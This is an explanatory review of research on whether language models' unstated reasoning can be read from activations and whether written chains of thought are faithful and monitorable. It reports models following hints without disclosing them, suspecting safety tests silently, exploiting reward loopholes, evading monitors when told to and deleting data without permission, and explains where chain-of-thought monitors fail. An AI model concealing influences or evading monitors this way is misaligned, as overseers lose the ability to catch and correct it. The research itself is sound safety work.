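# Hidden concepts and written reasoning in language models: whether unstated thoughts can be read out

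## How a language model computes and writes

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It turns words into long lists of numbers called activations, computes with those numbers, and produces its reply one small piece at a time. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People who want to know why a model did something usually start with that reasoning, but it is incomplete because models also compute with concepts they never write down. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to turn some of those hidden concepts into words.

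This matters most in safety testing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts them in simulated situations where they could do something harmful. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to retire it and is having an affair, which makes blackmail possible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a transcript in which the model declines to blackmail him and never mentions a test in its reasoning. For the same transcript, a tool that translates activations into sentences produced the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

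It is hard to confirm that a model holds an idea it hasn't written down, because nobody can look up the model's true belief and compare it with the tool's sentence. The tool's output is also sometimes false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the output quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain it. Researchers therefore check indirectly. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic and found that signs of suspicion in the tool's output became rarer, as they should if the tool tracks something real. To weigh this kind of evidence, it helps to know what an activation is and how little of it appears in the model's writing.

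### From text to activations and back

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example. Before the network processes this text, a fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while "crookedly" is split into several, including "ook" and "edly". Each token has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector (a list of numbers), which the network receives as its input for the token.

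From then on every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for one real model, Gaperon: 32 layers, and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Follow the last token of the prompt, "is", through a model of that size. It starts as 4,096 numbers that encode little more than the fact that the token is "is". Each layer then performs two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, earlier in the text, and a feed-forward step computes on whatever the position now holds. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, works something out, and adds the result back in. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the state after the last layer as a plain sum:

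$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{l}$$

Here $x^{0}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{l}$ is what the attention step of layer $l$ added, and $m^{l}$ is what its feed-forward step added. Below, "activation" means the value of this running vector at one position and one layer.

Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers rather than replacing it, so layer 20 can use whatever layer 10 contributed unless a layer in between cancels it. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to look for intermediate steps. In the example, the model must identify the animal as a spider before it can retrieve the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" represented in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced that component with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

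After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column gives its token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities. It uses only the scores at the last position, because only that position has access to the whole text so far. The program appends the new token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

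### What one word leaves out

A token carries much less information than the computation that produces it. At a single position, Gaperon computes 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in all, and then outputs one token from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, that choice carries at most 17 bits, about as much as 17 coin flips. The comparison is crude, because each layer's vector is mostly a copy of the one before it and nobody thinks every number stands for a separate idea. But the gap is so wide that it would remain even after a large correction for both. Gurnee and colleagues describe the output of tokens as a "significant bandwidth constraint" on the model's computation.

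Some information is lost before the program samples a token. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They inspected the activations partway through "crookedly" with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that lists the words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Across a range of layers the top word was "orange", but in the last few layers it was "edly", the fragment the model was about to write. The model wrote the sentence about the painting and didn't mention fruit. The final layers had therefore shifted to the next token before sampling, which discards more information by keeping only one token from the whole list of scores.

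A reader who sees only the "8" cannot tell whether the model used "spider" as an intermediate step or had memorised the phrase. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way, but more is at stake. A model could write "I won't send that email" whether its activations represented an objection to blackmail, a suspicion that the email account is fake, or both.

### Concepts as directions

It is not obvious how 4,096 numbers could hold "spider" at all. The usual working answer, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

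$$h \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + c_3 v_3 + \dots$$

where each $v_i$ is the direction for one concept and the weight $c_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. At any one moment nearly all the weights are zero. To ask how much "spider" an activation contains, one takes its inner product with the spider direction: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. Much of the research toolkit follows from this picture. A linear probe scores an activation along a chosen direction, steering adds a direction to see what changes, and ablation removes one.

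If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,096 dimensions could hold 4,096 concepts and no more. Networks get round this by letting directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Put red, green and blue on a flat plane as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each arrow's inner product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. Now add up the arrows for whichever colours are present and take the three readings:

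| Colours present | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Red and green | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a decoder treats every negative reading as zero. It reads red correctly when only red is active. When red and green are both active, it detects the right colours but at half their true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few concepts are active at once. Overlaps can be far smaller in thousands of dimensions than in this example, so far more directions fit.

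The overlap still makes activations harder to read, because an absent concept can get a nonzero score when others that share part of its direction are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that a nonlinear decoder can suppress this interference when few features are active, though this also shrinks the values of the features that are present. A purely linear readout is more limited, because recovering every possible combination of active features takes a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of how many are active together. A weak score for "fictional" on a single probe is therefore poor evidence that a model regards its situation as fiction.

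The idea that models represent concepts as directions is popular, but how far it holds in large models is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in very small networks and described it as "very unclear" what would carry over to real ones. Later work has found interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a single line. Most of the results in this field come from treating concepts as directions, but this approach probably misses some concepts altogether.

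### How later words use what was never written

Information that is not in the sampled token may still be available to the model. Activations at earlier positions stay in memory as the model writes, and attention at later positions can read them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts human working memory, which fades within seconds, with a model's ability to go back to what it computed at any earlier point in the text.

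Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later went back to that result. The researchers checked this with a separate method, attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal component contributed to an output. Components for "ends with 91" were active over the original problem, and the model drew on both numbers when it answered, but more strongly on the one it had computed itself. This is a single transcript, and attribution graphs give estimates, but both methods indicate that the number was carried from the question to the answer inside the activations.

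A layer can read from earlier positions only what lower layers computed there. If a result first appears near the top of the stack, the lower layers at the next position cannot read it. Once the model writes the result down, however, it becomes part of the input, and every layer can use it.

### Written, hidden and absent

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before or while it answers. The model samples these tokens the same way as any others, then takes them as input when it generates later ones. It uses them as working notes, and people read them as an explanation.

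A concept can relate to what a model writes in four ways. First, it may be *written*. In a version of the blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's reasoning usually opened with the statement that the situation was "clearly a test of my ethics". A reader can find a suspicion like that in the text without any special tool.

A concept may instead be *unverbalized but verbalizable*, meaning that the model doesn't write it anywhere in the transcript but represents it in a form it could put into words. The spider is one example, and the orange in the sentence about the painting is another. If the readout is right, Opus 4.6's suspicion in the opening example is also one.

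Some content is *represented but not verbalizable*, meaning that the model uses it, but not in the form it draws on to talk. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage whose lines were roughly equal in width. Claude broke its own line at about the right column, which would have been hard to do without some internal count of characters. But no number words appeared in the J-lens readout, and when the researchers changed the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties to those for numbers in the sixties, the line still broke in the same place.

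When the researchers asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", number words appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the same alteration now moved the answer to 65. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines verbalizable information as what a model does not output but could output if asked. The count would qualify under that definition, but the term is more useful when it describes the form information has at a given moment. The count was not in a reportable form while the model was only wrapping lines, and the question brought it into one. Asking a model about information it holds can therefore change whether that information is reportable.

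Finally, a concept may be *not represented at all*. Before the rigged tool returned its result, the activations of Opus 4.6 could not have contained the information that the result would be 492, because that information had not reached the model. Facts that a model learned in training but is not currently recalling are also absent from its activations. They are stored in its weights, the fixed numbers that define the network. For example, a model counting a spider's legs does not need to activate the capital of Mongolia. An absent concept is hard to distinguish from one that is present in a form the readout tool cannot read, since both give an empty readout.

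This report uses words such as "thought", "belief" and "suspicion" to describe functional states. A model suspects a test if its activations represent the situation as a test in a way that can affect what it then writes or does. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether such states come with any experience, and Anthropic says their experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything.

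## What a written chain of thought shows and leaves out

A chain of thought can reveal little to a reader even when it helps the model, so researchers judge it by two standards. It is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to predict or catch behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a task.

Text can be monitorable without being faithful. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives an invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model has a maths problem it cannot solve and a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It tries the problem, fails, and writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2. It gets 16, adds 7, and answers 23. The text misreports where the numbers came from, since the model took them from the clue. But anyone checking whether the model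 had solved the problem itself would see that it hadn't.

A chain of thought can also be faithful without being monitorable. Suppose a model with access to a company's files writes "These logs are over 90 days old, so delete them", and the logs' age really was its reason. A reviewer still can't tell from this whether the model checked that nobody was using the logs. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* therefore treats how much a model writes out as a separate part of monitorability.

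### Why text and process come apart

Models can do many easy reasoning steps without writing them down. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model can answer "8" without writing "spider", and this omission isn't deceptive. To test whether a model needs to write out a step, researchers check whether it can still answer correctly with no written reasoning.

A model may also settle on an answer first and write its reasons afterwards. One test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially between tasks. Another test looks for the final answer in the activations while the model is still writing. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible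 in the Chain-of-Thought*, cite work by Boppana and colleagues, who could decode one model's answer far earlier than a reader could detect it in the text. This suggests that the model may have settled on its answer early, though a model that leans towards an answer may still be checking it.

Sometimes a feature of the prompt affects a model's answer but isn't mentioned in its chain of thought. Comparing runs with and without that feature shows whether it affected the answer, but not whether the model represented that influence. The chain of thought may therefore leave the influence out because the model had no representation of it.

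Deliberate withholding is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence of a motive as well as an omission. It helps to know whether the model recognises what it left out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined blatantly illogical steps that models took without any planted hint, and asked the same models in fresh chats to grade their own reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking switched off, flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed such a step. The paper presents results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logic errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other questions in the 69-question set, which makes the result much weaker evidence, and recognising an error in a later chat is not the same as knowing about it while writing. A more direct test is to tell the model that someone is reading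 its reasoning and check whether it writes differently, as it ought to if it is hiding something from that reader.

These causes can also combine. A model might follow a hint, fail to mention it, and then write an argument for the answer that makes the hint look unnecessary.

### The hint experiments

Researchers usually look for unmentioned influences by adding a known one to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young describes it, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

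Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to write long chains of thought, inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

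Both models are now much less capable than the best current ones, and newer tests give more varied results. Young gave 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Five of the hints were added text, and these produced 10,276 switches. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint, and compared its judgments with those of a second classifier that first searched for telltale phrases.

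| Hint | What the model saw | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the phrase-first classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
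| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints, as judged by Claude. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. The models acknowledged hints involving social pressure least often and hints that suggested rule-breaking most often.

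The two columns differ most for the professor hint. The phrase-first classifier accepts any mention of what an expert said, while the judge checked whether the reasoning relied on it. Much of the difference probably comes from texts that mention the professor but then argue for the answer independently. The scoring rule has such a large effect that any single "faithfulness rate" is hard to take at face value. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

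A reader can also detect more of a hint's influence from a model's reasoning than from its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint nowhere. Someone reading only the answers would therefore miss the influence in most cases, compared with about one in eight for someone reading the reasoning. Among closed models, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed hints towards wrong answers to medical questions in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

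An AI agent is more likely to pick up someone's preferences from emails or notes it opens during a task than to find an answer key pasted into a question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, the model writes about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The researchers varied whether this cue came in the user's message or in a tool result, and whether it was a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

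They also asked for more than a mention. A model can note the user's politics once and then argue that side throughout, without ever writing that it has decided to tailor its answer. So they measured the share of answers that follow the cue while the reasoning records no such decision:

$$\text{unverbalized adoption} = \text{cue-following rate} \times (1 - \text{rate of stated commitment})$$

Unverbalized adoption is the share of answers that follow the cue with no mention in the reasoning of the decision to do so. If half the answers follow the cue and the decision appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For all 15 models, the decision appeared less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the cue. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM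 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Part of that gap may come from coincidence. Each question has only two sides, so a model that ignores the cue will still sometimes agree with the user, and it then has no decision to follow the cue that it could state. If models ignore more of the cues that arrive through tools, these coincidences make up more of the sample and lower the rate of stated commitment. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by keeping only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. They also told the models that someone would monitor their reasoning, which changed the gap by at most 0.07 on any model. That is some evidence against concealment as the main cause, at least in these models.

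*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model that leaves something out, such as a hint, has not necessarily misdescribed its reasoning, because not every part of its computation can be written out as a series of steps. This is a reasonable objection to calling the chain of thought "unfaithful". It is less reassuring for someone monitoring the model, who misses the hint's influence whether or not the model could have written it down.

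### When a task is too hard to do without writing

The hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is C" and answer C with no notes at all. Emmons and colleagues, METR, and Korbak and colleagues all argued in 2025 that this makes the results a poor guide to the cases that matter most. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so a hard enough task forces it to write down intermediate results.
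2. If the model needs the text to do the task, the text must carry information about how it does it.
3. A person or another model can read that information.
4. Seriously harmful behaviour is usually hard enough to need written reasoning.

If all four hold, a reader of the chain of thought can catch seriously harmful behaviour, even though the text is unreliable about small things.

A model can do only limited computation without writing because it has a fixed number of layers, and the lower ones cannot use a result from a later layer until the model writes it down. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…* (Dhoot, 2026) measures whether a hint is hard enough to need written reasoning. Its necessity score is a model's accuracy at decoding the hint with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. In one hint, the letters are numbered from A = 0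 and the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. If a model always decodes such hints with written reasoning and gets 25% without it, the rate expected from guessing among four options, the score is 0.75.

METR's experiment is the most direct test of whether written reasoning is informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. METR gave models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice letters, so a correct one almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty, and one was an email containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, with a note to add 4 to its solution. METR looked at 21,272 transcripts in which the model could not have used the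 clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three plausibly left out both the model's steps and any mention of the clue.

That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counted a text as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or wrote out every major step of deciphering it, so the text about the dream would pass. When METR required an acknowledgement, the models often failed even on complex clues. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them and keep working on the problem. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the steps appear in the text, but gives much less support to the claim that models disclose where those steps came from.

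Emmons and colleagues, whose work Dhoot summarises, compared simple and complex hints in Google's Gemini models. The models followed simple hints without disclosing them. With complex hints, they chose the hinted wrong answer little more often than they did with no hint, and when they followed the hint, they worked through it openly. Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including some from 2026. With simple hints, the rate of undisclosed following exceeded the no-hint baseline by between 0.03 (gpt-oss-120b) and 0.38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, it exceeded the baseline by at most 0.05. Dhoot notes that the models may have passed over complex hints either because they couldn't decode them silently or because they are less likely to hide an influence once they start reasoning about it.

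A model could depend on its written reasoning and still write it in a form that nobody else understands. Dhoot's experiments don't test for this, but METR's partly do. METR had OpenAI's o3 model read the reasoning and judge whether the model that wrote it had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and 96.2% of those where it wasn't. It was almost as accurate on clues so easy that the model never needed to write about them, presumably because reasoning that reaches a hard answer without the necessary steps looks odd.

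Those figures would be less reassuring in everyday use, where misbehaviour is rare. If one task in a thousand involved misbehaviour, then out of 100,000 tasks a detector this accurate would catch about 99 of the 100 bad ones. It would also raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in forty would be real.

The premise that harmful behaviour needs written reasoning has the least evidence. METR argues that planning covert sabotage seems complex enough that a model would benefit from writing out its reasoning. This is plausible for long schemes, but a model needs little planning to copy from an answer key it finds. Models can also do more without written reasoning as they improve. Dhoot found that most of the 11 models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

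Encouragingly, Dhoot found that models usually wrote the steps out even when they could have decoded a hint silently, and no combination of model and task led them to conceal the hint more than 30% of the time. Current models can therefore be monitored partly because they habitually write out steps they could keep silent. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be unfaithful in simple settings, but hold that complex problems often require models to write out their reasoning. In their paper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Korbak and colleagues called this view of a model's behaviour valuable but "fragile".

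### The case that reasoning is latent

In the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) starts by asking why a model reasons better after writing more. The improvement might come from the content of the text, from the model's hidden states, which the text only partly reports, or just from the extra computation that comes with more tokens, whatever they contain.

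These hypotheses make different predictions. If the answer depends mainly on the content of the text, changing a step in it should change the answer more than any comparable change to the activations. If extra computation alone is enough to improve answers, meaningless filler should help about as much as sensible reasoning. If the answer depends mainly on the hidden states, it should often appear in the activations before the model writes it, and altering the activations should change the answer even when there is no written reasoning.

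Wang thinks the evidence favours the view that reasoning happens in hidden states. In some studies, probes recovered accurate information about a situation from a model's activations even when its output was biased. In others, hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had written out the relevant reasoning. Steering a small number of internal features has also improved reasoning without any chain of thought. Filler tokens help on some tasks, which supports the hypothesis that a chain of thought helps by allowing extra computation, but that hypothesis cannot explain why particular internal features matter so much. The case that reasoning happens in the text is strongest for systems that force the answer to depend on it, for example by passing written steps to a separate program that solves them.

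Few of these studies held the amount of computation constant, and Wang acknowledges that most changed several things at once. Wang concludes only that latent reasoning should be the default working hypothesis, open to revision if well-controlled experiments show that changing the text has more effect than changing the hidden states. This seems reasonable as a proposal about what researchers should study, but the paper's title claims more than the evidence supports.

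This view conflicts less with the argument from necessity than it first appears to, because a model could do most of its work in its activations and still be unable to finish a long task without notes. Wang accepts that monitoring the text works best when a harmful behaviour really requires step-by-step computation, but how many behaviours require it is still disputed. If a model decides what to do in its activations and only then starts writing, the text can be long and sensible and still leave out why it made the choice. So for any given harmful behaviour, we would need to know whether the model decides before it writes or while it writes. Experiments on hints and arithmetic can't answer that for sabotage.

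### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This is the clearest sign that monitorability can fall from one model to the next.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured this. A second model, the monitor, reads a record of what Astra did and answers a question about it, and a grader compares the answer with the known facts. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study. In some, which resemble the hint experiments, OpenAI changes something in the prompt and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps Astra took to solve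 a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

For most text lengths, monitors did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, whether they saw only the chain of thought or everything the model wrote and did. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did somewhat better with Astra. Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

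In two tests, OpenAI's changes to the prompt still shifted the pattern of Astra's answers over many runs, but the reasoning in each run gave what looked like an independent case for the answer. As in the hint experiments, the reasoning did not mention the influence. Here the influence is harder to detect because it shows up only in the statistics, and no single transcript gives a reader grounds to suspect it.

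Astra's shorter written reasoning fits the worry that models may not need to write their reasoning down. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, so it needs to write less. It is less clear whether Astra also withholds things deliberately. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but this doesn't show that it is inclined to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary-looking text, which is consistent with the premise that necessary reasoning stays readable.

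OpenAI says its findings are largely based on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, but the model's chain of thought also became less informative on the standard tests, where nobody asked it to hide anything. The company also stresses that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the monitor relies partly on written reasoning, a model that writes less of it could collect fewer flags without behaving better. Many of the flagged acts, however, such as deleting data without permission, would be visible without the written reasoning.

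OpenAI has not settled on a cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more computation internally. They worried more about the precedent for other companies than about Astra's own reasoning. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The alternatives it is investigating include monitoring a model's activations directly.

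## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needs less written reasoning than earlier models. The number of layers in any model sets an upper limit on how much it can work out before it writes anything. To find out how much models manage in practice, researchers make them answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

### The limit set by depth

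Suppose a model has 80 layers, and one step of reasoning, such as recalling a fact, takes 10 of them. If each step needs the result of the one before, the first step uses layers 1 to 10, the second uses layers 11 to 20, and the eighth uses the last 10. To take a ninth step, the model has to write a token, which then goes through all 80 layers at the next position.

Attention between positions doesn't let a model do more dependent steps than its layers allow, because it can't carry a result down to a lower layer. Steps that don't depend on each other need far fewer layers, because the model can do them side by side in the same ones.

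The ten layers per step are an invented figure, and real steps vary. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a more exact measure. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard model:

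$$\text{depth} \approx L \times (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is how many numbers an activation contains, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of a layer's work is long sums. A computer can add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, so doubling the length of a sum adds only one more round. With 80 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the size of the activations would raise it only to 7,200.

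Models can therefore grow much larger without getting much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has increased slowly in open-weight models over recent years, and that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have lengthened models' reasoning mainly by having them write more. By design, the measure does not account for training that makes a model's text hard to understand. It counts ordinary tokens as readable regardless, so that developers can calculate it before training begins.

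### What meaningless tokens add

A researcher can give a model more positions without letting it write anything useful by placing filler such as "1 2 3 … 100" between the question and the answer. Each filler token adds a set of activations that later positions can use. Because the filler is the same for every question, it can't carry an intermediate result back to layer 1. It therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. A model asked to add five numerical facts might recall them at different positions and combine them at the end.

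*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common benchmarks, but warns that larger models might. Filler did help a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, it raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems that the model had to answer immediately.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models more systematically. The three tasks were to multiply two four-digit numbers, work out an expression with five to seven nested operations, and count the variables in a short piece of code. They switched off written reasoning and showed each model ten worked examples, with or without filler. The counting task was too easy for most of the leading models. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models on the other two tasks, first without filler and then with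 the numbers 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
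| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 may be unreliable. For most models, the researchers inserted the filler themselves, but the interfaces for Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models don't allow this, and that may have affected which answers were included in the comparison. The gains of 10 and 11 points for Opus 4.5 don't have this problem.

The effect of filler also depends on which sequence is used, not just on how many positions it adds. Some sequences lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples but raised it when the prompt had ten. A filler sequence can change how a model responds to the prompt as well as give it room to compute.

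Two experiments tested whether models work on the question at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the researchers transplanted what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question into another, the answers swapped as well. This is strong evidence that the models were working on the question there. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions' access to the question, Qwen3-235B kept its gain on multiplication in the version with no worked examples. That gain can't have come from work on the particular problem at those positions. Filler probably helps through more than one mechanism, and a higher score alone isn't enough to identify which.

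Training did little to strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, and the model came to strongly favour certain fillers, such as colours and fruits for multiplication. It became more likely to get at least one answer right in eight attempts, but hardly more likely to be right on any single attempt, and filler no longer gave any advantage when they tested it afterwards. Fine-tuning on examples didn't help either. When they rewarded the model for moving its work on one question into the written reasoning for another, it exploited loopholes in the scoring instead.

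A different training method, which gradually removes written steps during fine-tuning, has done better. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues, who used it to train a model that solved over half of a set of grade-school maths problems without writing any reasoning. The method lets the model fit more of its reasoning into its existing layers.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden rule while doing its main task as accurately as before.

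### Two facts in a row

The simplest test for chains of dependent steps is a two-hop question, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model has to find the age, 86, before it can find the element, radon.

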